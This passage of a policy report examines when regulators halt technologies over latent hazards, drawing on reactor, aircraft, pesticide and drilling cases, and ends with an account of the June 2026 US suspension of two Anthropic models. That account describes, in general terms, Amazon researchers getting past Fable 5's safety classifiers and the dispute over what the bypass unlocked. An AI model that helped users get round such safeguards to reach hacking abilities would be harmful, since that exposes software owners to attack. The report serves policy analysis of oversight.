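The extent of the 1979 error mattered because one earthquake could both break a cooling pipe and disable the emergency system needed to deal with the break. Senator Hart asked why the NRC had closed five reactors over a hypothetical earthquake when it had let some reactors of the Three Mile Island design run for weeks after a real accident. The NRC replied that it had judged the earthquake risk to be as high or higher. It reasoned that a repeat of Three Mile Island would require several things to go wrong in a particular order, and that operators had since received new instructions and training. The NRC did later have those reactors shut down temporarily for modifications. The comparison is still awkward for the accident view because, for several weeks in 1979, the NRC kept reactors closed over a calculation while letting others run after a partial meltdown at a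 plant of similar design.

### When a quick repair helps

A known and quick repair explains the Airbus order well. Most of the jets only needed their previous software restored, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights. Some older jets needed a new computer. Regulators could therefore halt more than half of the A320 fleet with tolerable disruption.

The reactor shutdowns differed in how clear it was what needed repair. The Korean repair was obvious, but slow enough that the commission expected electricity shortages through the summer. In France nobody knew whether there was anything to repair. In the American case, the owners had to repeat more than 200 computer runs to find out, and engineers had to review each one. *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979), a memorandum to the NRC's commissioners, estimated that the plants could restart between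 the end of April and early June if all went well. The Maine plant, where the owner had found nothing that needed changing, got permission to restart on 24 May, and the others got it in August. At Beaver Valley the new calculations called for changes to six pipe supports, three extra shock absorbers and at least one reinforced joint.

Regulators may decide against a halt if they expect a repair soon. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying partly because it expected new software within months. The Airbus repair was ready on the day of the order, so waiting would have saved the airlines little. Regulators seem to find it harder to order a halt when the company says a repair is almost finished than when one is already available.

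Restart conditions can also affect how a company makes repairs. Kenneke noticed that the owners of the five reactors preferred more elaborate calculations to new hardware, apparently because a physical change might require a public hearing before restart. At other plants, owners had sometimes offered to strengthen the pipe supports rather than do more analysis. The restart conditions were meant to make the reactors safer, but they may have encouraged the owners to look for a calculation that the existing pipes could pass.

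### Admitted errors and disputed dangers

Three of the four companies or their contractors more or less admitted the error. Airbus asked airlines to make the change before EASA required it, EDF's own analyses identified the suspect steel, and Beaver Valley's owner explained the fault in the program. But the admissions were not always prompt. Over five months, the NRC received a report of a problem, a withdrawal of that report, and finally an assurance that all was well. It might have accepted the assurance if the inspector had been less persistent. In South Korea, nobody disclosed the problem until the whistleblower reported it.

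By the time of each order, nobody seriously disputed the basic fact behind it: the program added loads wrongly, the certificates were false, the steel held too much carbon, or the aircraft had pitched down. Companies and politicians argued about how much it mattered. Stone and Webster's witnesses told Congress that the NRC could have cut the reactors' power, watched for earthquakes or put more staff on duty instead of shutting the reactors down. In a letter to Representative John Dingell, the NRC (1979) rejected all three measures, saying that lower power would leave the pressure in the pipes unchanged, nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately, and extra staff would not make the pipes stronger. The NRC held these alternatives to a stricter standard than it applied to the small measures it accepted at Davis-Besse in 2001.

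At Davis-Besse, only a shutdown could reveal whether the nozzles had cracked. The 1979 error, however, could be checked on a computer in Boston while the reactors were running. Officials are in a much better position to order a halt when they can confirm the hazard beforehand.

### Who had to weigh the cost

All four regulators already had the power to act. A fast halt surely requires that power, but having it is not enough, because the NRC and the FAA also had it in the cases where they waited. The factors it allowed them to ignore may matter more. In 1979 the NRC's lawyers advised that it had to decide primarily on safety and had no authority to consider broad economic effects such as the demand for imported oil. It could consider costs only when choosing extra measures beyond an adequate level of protection. Denton told reporters much the same, according to the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five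 large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979).

The shutdowns came when revolution in Iran had cut the supply of oil, and three of the four reactors that would otherwise have been running had to be replaced with oil-fired power. By the NRC's figures, replacement power cost $160,000 a day for Beaver Valley, $330,000 for the New York plant, $340,000 for Surry and $450,000 for Maine. Multiplying these figures by the days each reactor was closed gives a total of about $160 million. Devanney, in *Without regard to economic and social costs*, puts the cost at $350 million or more and argues that any sane comparison of costs and benefits would have kept the plants running. The $350 million estimate assumes an extra 180,000 barrels of oil a day, more than double the 75,000 in the NRC's figures.

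After the correction, Devanney's argument holds up better than the estimate. In March Denton estimated that each site had a yearly chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of an earthquake stronger than the design allowed for. The four reactors together lost about a year and a half of operation, so even at the higher figure the chance of such an earthquake during the halt was about 1 in 700. If the earthquake were certain to cause a disaster, the halt would have been worth its cost only if the disaster cost more than $110 billion. The NRC later allowed for much more frequent earthquakes, at the extreme one every 50 years in Maine. Its highest estimates would lower the break-even loss to about $25 billion, and badly supported pipes might also fail in a weaker earthquake. The halt was defensible on these figures but far from obviously worthwhile.

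Kenneke reported that neither the NRC staff nor the owners were weighing the risk of continued operation against the cost of the shutdown, partly because it was so hard to predict what a severe earthquake would do. At Davis-Besse, the NRC did estimate the risk, and the estimate became a reason to wait. A regulator that checks only whether the proof of safety is sound can order a halt much faster than one that checks whether the halt is worth its cost, but it will also order some halts that are not worth their cost.

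### Complaints, and the accident that ended them

Politicians objected to the 1979 order at once. Coleman (1979), the attorney general of Virginia, wrote to the NRC that the Surry shutdown could cost $12 million a month and that nobody had ever recorded an earthquake within 25 miles of the plant. He argued that Surry was safer than Beaver Valley because it stood on soil instead of bedrock, but according to the NRC, both stood on soil. The New York plant's owner asked the NRC to cancel the order immediately. However, Time's *Five Eastern nuclear plants are turned off for safety checks* said the closures should reassure people who had just seen *The China Syndrome*, a film in which a power company outwits its regulator.

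On 28 March, 15 days after the order, the reactor at Three Mile Island, which the order had not covered, partly melted down. According to The Patriot's *Nuclear Leak Explanation Demanded* (1979), many members of Congress were already questioning the five closures when the accident happened. That day Representative Eugene Atkinson, who had criticised the order, introduced a bill to stop power companies from charging customers for the cost of government-ordered shutdowns. We cannot know whether the NRC could have kept the reactors closed until August if the accident had not happened. The order shows that a latent hazard can lead to a halt, but it is poor evidence that political support for one will last five months.

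South Korea is better evidence on that point. *S. Korea halts two more reactors over faulty parts* (Park, 2013) reported that ten of the country's 23 reactors were offline for various reasons and that the government had warned of "unprecedented" power shortages. Much of the anger was nevertheless directed at the people responsible for the cables. The head of the state-owned operator stepped down (Bellona, *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling*, 2013), and prosecutors brought charges. Anyone can understand a forged certificate, even without being able to judge whether a cable would survive a reactor accident, so the fraud probably helped make the shutdowns politically acceptable, as an accident usually does.

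Winter demand for electricity made the French halt harder to sustain. In January 2017 EDF asked to postpone one inspection by two weeks because of the risk to the grid, according to ASN's *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel*. ASN had already approved restarts at other reactors as their results came in, which must have made the remaining closures easier to bear.

### Halts that leave little trace

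These four cases are well-known halts that make useful comparisons, but they are not a representative sample and can't show how often regulators act early. The cases in which regulators let machines keep running are a biased selection too, because Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX became famous when something went badly wrong. Regulators must also have let many suspect machines run without consequence, and hardly anyone has a reason to write about those.

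Halts made without an emergency order are especially easy to miss. According to the list that the NRC sent to Senator Hart, two reactors at Brunswick, in North Carolina, shut down voluntarily over the same error in earthquake calculations. At Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, the review found faulty shock absorbers, and the plant's existing operating rules required it to close. The five closures that needed an order made national news, while these three take up a few words in a table. A count based on press reports or emergency orders would leave out the cases in which early action was least controversial.

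### What carries over to AI

The condition most obviously missing for AI is a regulator with the power to order a halt. No American agency licenses frontier models, so a company also has no official proof of safety to lose.

Congress could require developers to show that their safeguards work before releasing a model. A regulator could then order a halt when the evidence proved unreliable, without having to predict a catastrophe. Three of the four grounds for action in Anthropic's June framework work roughly like this. However, a new jailbreak would discredit part of nearly every developer's evidence. The NRC faced a similar problem when two dozen plants turned out to share an error, and it mostly closed those where the error affected many safety systems. An AI regulator could likewise consider whether a jailbreak defeats one filter on a few harmless requests or every safeguard against a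 grave danger.

Regulators and companies should also be able to agree on the facts in some AI cases. A regulator can often repeat a jailbreak within minutes, without taking the model off the market, which is far easier than inspecting a nozzle inside a reactor. A flaw found in one copy of a model is also stronger evidence about the others, because copies with the same safeguards are alike, whereas the NRC had to guess that the same program had caused similar errors in differently built plants. It will be harder to agree on what a successful jailbreak would let someone do. An AI company could dispute this at least as easily as Stone and Webster could dispute the chance of an earthquake.

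The Airbus remedy, returning to older software, suits AI models that run on the developer's own computers. If the latest version introduced a danger, the developer can go back to the previous one, perhaps within hours. Airlines lost little by going back, but an AI company's customers would lose the abilities they had switched for. Going back does not help if the older model has the same weakness, and nobody can enforce it once people have downloaded the newer model.

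Fraud is probably the ground for a halt that would apply best to AI. If a developer falsified the results of a safety evaluation, the public would not need to understand the evaluation to want the model withdrawn, and a regulator would not need to prove that the model was dangerous. But a halt would depend on an insider reporting the fraud, as happened in South Korea, and on a law that treats a false safety report as grounds for a halt.

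Congress would also have to decide whether the regulator may ignore the cost of a halt. In 1979 the NRC could close five reactors during an oil crisis because its lawyers had told it that oil prices were outside its remit. Anthropic's October draft would have a judge consider the cost. Had the NRC faced a similar rule, the owners' lawyers could have cited Virginia's fuel bill against the order, along with Denton's earthquake figures.

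## What statutes and courts require before a halt

None of the main American laws on emergency halts requires anyone to have been hurt. They refer to conditions that may develop or harm that is likely, and courts have mostly read those words literally. Judges who blocked or delayed a halt usually did so for other reasons, such as that the order was far broader than the evidence supported.

### The words that trigger a halt

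| Power | Triggering words | When the company can object |
|---|---|---|
| FAA airworthiness directive | An "unsafe condition" that is "likely to exist or develop" in other products of the same design | Before the rule takes effect, or afterwards if the danger is urgent |
| NRC immediately effective order | "the public health, safety, or interest so requires" | Afterwards |
| Suspension of a drug's approval | "an imminent hazard to the public health" | Afterwards, at a fast hearing |
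| Suspension of a pesticide | Continued use during the proceedings "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects" | Before, or afterwards in an emergency |

The FAA comes closest to requiring that something has already gone wrong, but a crack is enough, as it was for the 737NG. The drug rules are the most explicit that harm need not have occurred. Under an FDA regulation, "the occurrence of the final anticipated injury is not essential" to an imminent hazard, and officials can declare one at any point in the chain of events that leads to harm. Even so, officials may not use such a power until people have been harmed. In its best-known use, in 1977, the health secretary suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid, after patients had died.

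### Tumours in mice

The fullest case law concerns pesticides. A company can sell a pesticide in the United States only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. Cancelling a registration can take a year or two of hearings, but the EPA can suspend the registration in the meantime if it finds an imminent hazard.

In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund asked the EPA to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two related insecticides that farmers mostly applied to cornfield soil. The EPA began proceedings to cancel them in March 1971 but declined to suspend them, partly because the case against them rested on "theoretical data". The group sued. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, told the EPA to reconsider. It explained that a hazard was imminent if there was a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two of proceedings, even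 if there was no crisis. The EPA again declined to suspend the chemicals, but did so in October 1974, a year into the cancellation hearings.

Shell, the only American manufacturer, challenged the EPA's suspension of aldrin and dieldrin. No one could identify a person in whom aldrin had caused cancer. The EPA had found tumours in five strains of mice and thought it strongly probable that the chemicals also caused cancer in rats. It also knew that people were absorbing dieldrin, which was found in more than 96% of the human fat samples tested in each year from 1970 to 1972. The D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, in an opinion by Leventhal (1975).

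Shell argued that cancer tests on mice are a poor guide to the risk in people. Leventhal replied that this was a question for the agency's scientists, and that better evidence was unavailable. Researchers could not ethically test carcinogens on people, and they could not find an unexposed comparison group because nearly everyone already carried the residues. The court would not require "impossible proofs". Because a suspension is only a preliminary judgment, the support of respectable scientists was enough for the EPA, even if other respectable scientists disagreed. The burden of showing that the product was safe stayed with Shell.

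Shell also complained that farmers would switch to heptachlor, which caused tumours in mice as well and was still on sale. AI companies could make the same argument about a rival's model. Leventhal answered that no law requires the government to attack every evil at once. He added that only about 1.5 million extra pounds of heptachlor and the related chlordane would be available for corn in 1975, against 7.6 million pounds of aldrin, so the suspension would still reduce the total risk. This second reply would be weaker for AI, since a rival can usually serve many more customers without waiting for new stock. The EPA later suspended many uses of heptachlor and chlordane too. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1976), the same court upheld that order and confirmed that once the agency has made an initial case for a hazard, the company has to prove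 safety.

### Acting before the hearing

A manufacturer can delay an ordinary suspension by asking for a hearing, as a brief by the Department of Justice explains. In an emergency, the EPA can suspend a pesticide at once and hold the hearing afterwards. A federal court in Michigan upheld such an order against the herbicides 2,4,5-T and Silvex. It compared the order to a temporary restraining order, which a judge uses to freeze a situation until there is time for a proper argument (Environmental Law Reporter's *Dow Chem. Co. v. Blum* (1979)). The EPA had to consider how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, what benefits the product had, and how good its own information was. Serious harm also had to be substantially likely within a shorter period, the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take.

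This way of measuring imminence makes it easier to call a hazard imminent when the procedure is slow. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of causing serious harm in any given year. The chance of harm is about 28% over an 18-month cancellation proceeding but only about 5% over a three-month hearing. A government that promised companies very fast hearings would therefore make its own emergency orders harder to justify.

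In October 1986 the EPA used the emergency power against dinoseb, a weedkiller that early studies had linked to birth defects and male sterility. Growers in the Pacific Northwest sued, and in *Love v. Thomas* (1988) a federal appeals court agreed that the order was arbitrary. Judge Kozinski, writing for the court, did not doubt the evidence of danger but found that the EPA had barely looked at dinoseb's benefits, which the statute required it to weigh against the risks. The agency had given a few busy staff about two weeks to assess nearly 100 uses. They started with the largest crops and, in the words of an EPA economist, "flat ran out of resources" around peas and beans.

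Northwest growers of the neglected crops stood to lose $39.2 million in a year. Pea farmers had nothing but dinoseb to control black nightshade, a weed whose poisonous berries are about the size of a pea. The EPA had time to learn this, because nobody would spray these fields until the following March or April. Kozinski added that the EPA need not study every region's economy before acting if people's health is in immediate danger. The growers won, but the EPA cancelled dinoseb in June 1988, and the same court affirmed the cancellation in *Northwest Food Processors Association v. Reilly*.

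### A weedkiller that would never have caused a visible accident

The EPA did not issue another order of this type for almost 40 years. In August 2024 it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. In 2013 the agency had asked the manufacturer, AMVAC, for more than 20 studies, due in January 2016. AMVAC delivered the most important one, on the thyroid, only in August 2022, after the EPA had threatened to suspend the product over the missing data (EPA (2024)).

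The thyroid study found that DCPA disturbed the hormones of rat fetuses at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram a day, while their mothers showed no harm at ten times that dose. The EPA estimated that some workers were absorbing up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. In people, such a disturbance before birth can lower a child's IQ and impair movement for life. Waiting for an observable failure would have been pointless because, according to the emergency order in the Federal Register (2024), the damage might not be obvious at birth, and people would be unlikely to trace it to a pesticide when it did appear.

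AMVAC had already promised to stop selling DCPA until the EPA approved new safety instructions. The EPA issued its order anyway because growers still had supplies, the agency could not check or enforce the promise, and AMVAC could have resumed sales at any time. The order banned use as well as sale, except for returning the product to the company. The EPA had also examined the benefits crop by crop, which it had failed to do with dinoseb. It found that growers of bok choy, kale and green onions would suffer most, but that the effect on shoppers would be small.

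The DCPA order is the clearest American example of an emergency halt based on laboratory findings, but it has two weaknesses as a precedent. AMVAC gave up the product within weeks, so the order was never tested in court. The EPA had also published its assessment of the risk in May 2023 and spent much of the 15 months before the order discussing remedies with the company. A judge who followed the dinoseb ruling might have asked why an emergency could wait so long. The agency could have answered that it had used the time to gather evidence and find out whether anything short of a halt would work.

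### Dangers that judges allowed to continue

In 1975, the year of the aldrin decision, another federal appeals court faced a similar scientific question and did not order an immediate halt. The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and washed about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. People in Duluth and other towns drank the water. In 1973 the federal government and its allies argued that the waste contained fibres much like asbestos, which was known to cause cancer in workers who breathed it. After 139 days of trial and more than 100 witnesses, a district judge ordered the plant to stop all discharges at once, which meant closing it. The appeals court suspended that order two days later.

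In its final decision in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Bright, 1975), the court accepted that a potential threat to health was enough for a court order. But it found no proven harm to anyone and no imminent danger, so it gave the company reasonable time to move its waste onto land or close. Reserve had to start reducing its dust immediately, because the fibres in the air seemed more dangerous than those in the water. The plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore (Resources' *Compromise on taconite*). A later ruling set a July 1977 deadline for ending the dumping in the lake (Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co*, 1976), but it continued until 1980.

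The evidence about aldrin was somewhat stronger, but the cases also differed in who had the burden of proof. Shell needed a registration and had to show that its product deserved one. Reserve had a state permit to use the lake, and the governments that wanted to stop it had to sue. The judges in the aldrin case asked only whether an agency's decision to impose a halt was reasonable, while those in Minnesota had to choose the remedy themselves, knowing that it could affect thousands of jobs. The governments relied partly on nuisance law, as California does in its suit against OpenAI, and a judge in such a case has wide freedom to choose a gradual remedy.

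Judges also defer to an agency that decides not to act. In 1973 the campaigner Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth asked a federal court to stop 20 reactors because of doubts about their emergency cooling. The court dismissed the suit, partly because the question belonged first to the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Ray* (1973). They then asked the Commission itself, arguing that nobody had suitably established that the cooling systems would work, as Robinson summarised it in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The Commission refused because the systems met its standards, and in 1975 the D.C. Circuit found the refusal reasonable (Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975)).

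The same court upheld both a halt based on evidence from mice and a refusal to halt reactors whose cooling nobody had tested at full scale. The decisions are consistent because in both cases the judges left a disputed technical question to the agency. The agency's decision therefore matters far more than the lawsuit that follows it to anyone seeking a halt based on evidence of a latent hazard.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

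A court can block a halt even after a visible disaster. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. On 28 May, with the well still leaking, the Interior Department suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including 33 already under way. Companies that served the rigs sued and won, even though federal law allowed the government to suspend drilling over a "threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" without waiting for a second spill.

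In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, the district judge, Feldman (2010), could not see how the department's findings justified such a broad moratorium. Its safety report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the moratorium began at 500. The report did not analyse the risk at the other 33 wells, and most of the rigs had passed an inspection after the explosion. Officials had apparently not considered suspending individual rigs only until they met new safety rules. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. The report also gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, when most of them had not agreed to it.

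Regulators sometimes ground every aircraft of a type because one has crashed, as the FAA did with the MD-11. But those aircraft share a design, whereas many companies were drilling in the Gulf with different equipment and crews. The explosion proved that one well had been dangerous, but to stop the others, officials had to infer that they were dangerous too, and they had not written that inference down.

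The ruling had little practical effect. After it, an official told the industry that a second moratorium was coming, and at least one executive took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July, 20 days after the ruling, the department replaced the first moratorium with one of the same scope that gave fuller reasons and cited more evidence. The new order lasted until 12 October. Feldman held the department in contempt for evading the injunction and awarded the companies about $530,000, but an appeals court reversed the finding (Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*).

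No higher court decided whether the original moratorium was lawful. The Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010) dismissed the government's appeal because that moratorium was no longer in effect, though one judge objected and wanted the court to decide the question. Feldman's reasoning is therefore one judge's preliminary view, and it is contested. A legal scholar who had criticised his reasoning at the time called the later contempt ruling "beyond the pale" in Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012). Still, officials drafting a halt would be wise to assume that another judge might reason as Feldman did.

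### Japanese judges and reactors that had not failed

Japanese courts have gone further than American ones and stopped reactors that the regulator had approved. The Takahama 3 and 4 reactors had met the stricter safety standards Japan adopted after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In March 2016 the district court in Otsu barred both from operating, at the request of residents of a neighbouring prefecture. Takahama 3 was running at the time, and the order was the first Japanese injunction to stop a working reactor. The court held that the owner, Kansai Electric, had the relevant information and had not adequately explained why the plant was safe, particularly against earthquakes. It did not find that an accident was likely.

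In December 2017 the high court in Hiroshima barred Ikata 3, a reactor on the island of Shikoku, from operating until the end of September 2018. The reactor was already closed for an inspection. Under the regulator's guidelines, a site was unsuitable if hot gas and rock from a volcanic eruption could reach it. The court thought that nobody could rule this out at Ikata, given the scale of an eruption about 90,000 years ago at Mount Aso, about 130 kilometres away.

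Neither injunction lasted. The Osaka high court lifted the Takahama order in March 2017, finding that the new standards were reasonable and that the plant met them. In September 2018 the Hiroshima high court reversed its own decision on Ikata because it found little evidence that such a large eruption would happen during the reactor's lifetime. The same court stopped Ikata 3 again in January 2020 and allowed it to restart in March 2021.

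The Japanese injunctions show that a court can halt a technology over a purely latent hazard. Such a halt may be unstable, because the judges decided for themselves how much safety was enough, against the regulator's view, and other judges could decide differently on much the same evidence. The Fukushima accident must also have influenced them, although the reactors they halted had suffered no serious accident of their own.

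### Europe's power to recall a model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a test can lead to the withdrawal of an AI model. The Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health and safety as well as actual ones, so a model can meet it before anyone has been harmed.

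Under Article 92, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this when a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can require access to the model and its source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can also ask the developer to reduce the risk.

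Article 93 requires a serious concern only for requests to reduce a risk. A request for a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would surely expect at least as much evidence for the harsher step. The Commission's request is not an order in the American sense, but a developer that refuses it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any commitments the developer offers binding. The EPA had no such way to enforce AMVAC's promise about DCPA.

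These developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers under Articles 92 and 93 took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled a model in the first four months, so no court has interpreted the powers.

In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, pointed out that a scientific committee had found no immediate risk. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that authorities need not wait until a risk has become real, but that they cannot rely on a "purely hypothetical" one and must first assess the science as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. If a court applied the same standard to halting an AI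 model, a well-documented evaluation of the model might well meet it, but a rumour of a jailbreak would not.

### The record for an AI halt based on tests

If Congress creates a power to halt AI models, the older cases give a fair idea of what evidence officials will need on file.

Officials would have to connect the test result to a danger outside the laboratory. In the aldrin case, the EPA had evidence that tumours in mice predict cancer in people, and residues in human fat showed that people were absorbing the chemical. A high score on a test of biological knowledge would be comparable to the mouse tumours alone. Officials would also need to show that the ability helps someone do harm, perhaps by testing how much risk the model adds, and that the public can use that ability. If this requires a jailbreak, the court would want to know whether the technique works on the version now on sale,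 how often it succeeds and how much skill it takes.

The record should also explain why the harm is likely to occur before an ordinary hearing could finish. This is harder to show for AI than for pesticides, because farmers were already spraying DCPA, while a model may cause harm only if a malicious user exploits it. Evidence that people were already attempting the attack would help a great deal. Without it, officials could argue that the harm would be irreversible and that millions of people had access to the model, but they would be relying on an estimate that the company's experts would dispute.

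A halt should stop only what the evidence covers. A flaw in one model justifies stopping every copy of it, but is weak evidence about the company's other models and weaker still about a rival's. Officials should also record why it would not be enough to take a smaller step, such as blocking requests about biology, admitting only vetted customers or returning to an earlier version. The EPA did this for AMVAC's proposals, and one of Feldman's main complaints was that the Interior Department did not. If the statute requires officials to consider costs, even a quick estimate of how the halt would affect hospitals or security teams would be much safer than none.

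Courts will excuse haste in a real emergency but are less likely to excuse a misleading account of what experts thought. An agency should therefore keep the exact version of the model and the prompts, record the number of attempts and the failures, report any disagreement among its testers, and let the developer repeat the test. Classified results would make this difficult, because a judge can read them in private but the company cannot easily answer evidence it has not seen.

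Under Anthropic's October draft, the judge owes the agency no deference, so even a good agency record would count for less. The D.C. Circuit was able to uphold the aldrin suspension without deciding whether mice are a reliable guide to human cancer. A judge applying the October draft would have to decide whether AI evaluations are a reliable guide to actual harm. Judges in Minnesota and Japan decided similar questions about fibres and volcanoes. Congress could prevent a likely dispute over the word "imminent" by adopting the definition in pesticide law, which treats a risk as imminent if harm is likely before the proceedings end.

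## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government halted a deployed commercial AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department acted on a test result from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, although nobody had reported any harm. The department published neither its order nor its evidence, so most of what is publicly known comes from the government, Anthropic and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

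### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so its safety depended on its safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

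Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that officials had heard about the release several times and had not objected. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, another source told Reuters that officials had approved it.

Some officials already distrusted the company, however. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

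Amazon's researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies. At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

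By Anthropic's account, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down within 90 minutes. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The ban covered the company's own foreign staff. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

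About a day had passed since Jassy's call, whereas the NRC had taken five days to act on the earthquake error in 1979.

### Two accounts of one test

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, gave its account of events on X the next day. Tom's Hardware and Rozenshtein both report that account, which differs from Anthropic's on nearly every important point.

| | The administration | Anthropic |
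|---|---|---|
| The flaw | A bypass of the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos | A narrow bypass that unlocked one kind of borderline request |
| What it allowed | The operation of a cyber weapon | The discovery of a few minor software flaws, already known |
| Other models | None had reached the level of Mythos | Weaker public models could find the same flaws |
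| Friday's talks | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and did not explain the threat |
| The order | A reluctant last resort | A misunderstanding |

Both accounts of Friday may be partly true. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to pull the model, while Anthropic's side dates the ultimatum to the afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Amazon had already told the company about the bypass, which weakens that complaint, but Anthropic still had to guess that the officials were relying on Amazon's report.

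Anthropic has published more than the government about the flaw's seriousness. It later tried Amazon's examples on other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic did not mention this in its first statement. All eight other models it tested could do the same.

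These results show that Amazon's examples were easy, but not that the bypass would have failed on hard ones, because a model with its full abilities unlocked would also solve easy problems. A better test would have been to try the bypass on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published account describes no such test. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, which it has not published.

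Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ask every day. Hers is the best outside opinion available, although Anthropic showed her the report. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about what Amazon had demonstrated, but how much further the bypass could have gone is still unknown.

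Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He indicated that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments. If the order was based on an evaluation, that evaluation was either very quick or had begun before Amazon called. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That view of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order. But the official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first round of changes as inadequate.

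### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, confirmed Rozenshtein's guess that the department had relied on export-control law. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. BIS has mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. BIS can send one without first inviting public comment, and Kessler told Congress that it does not need formal agreement from the other departments that review licence applications.

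Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Neither requires anyone to have been harmed, so a latent hazard can satisfy both.

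The order went much further than the first provision seems to allow. It covered Britons and Canadians as well as Russians, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for imposing a licence requirement on every foreigner because of that worry. The second provision has a procedural difficulty. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the same statute requires.

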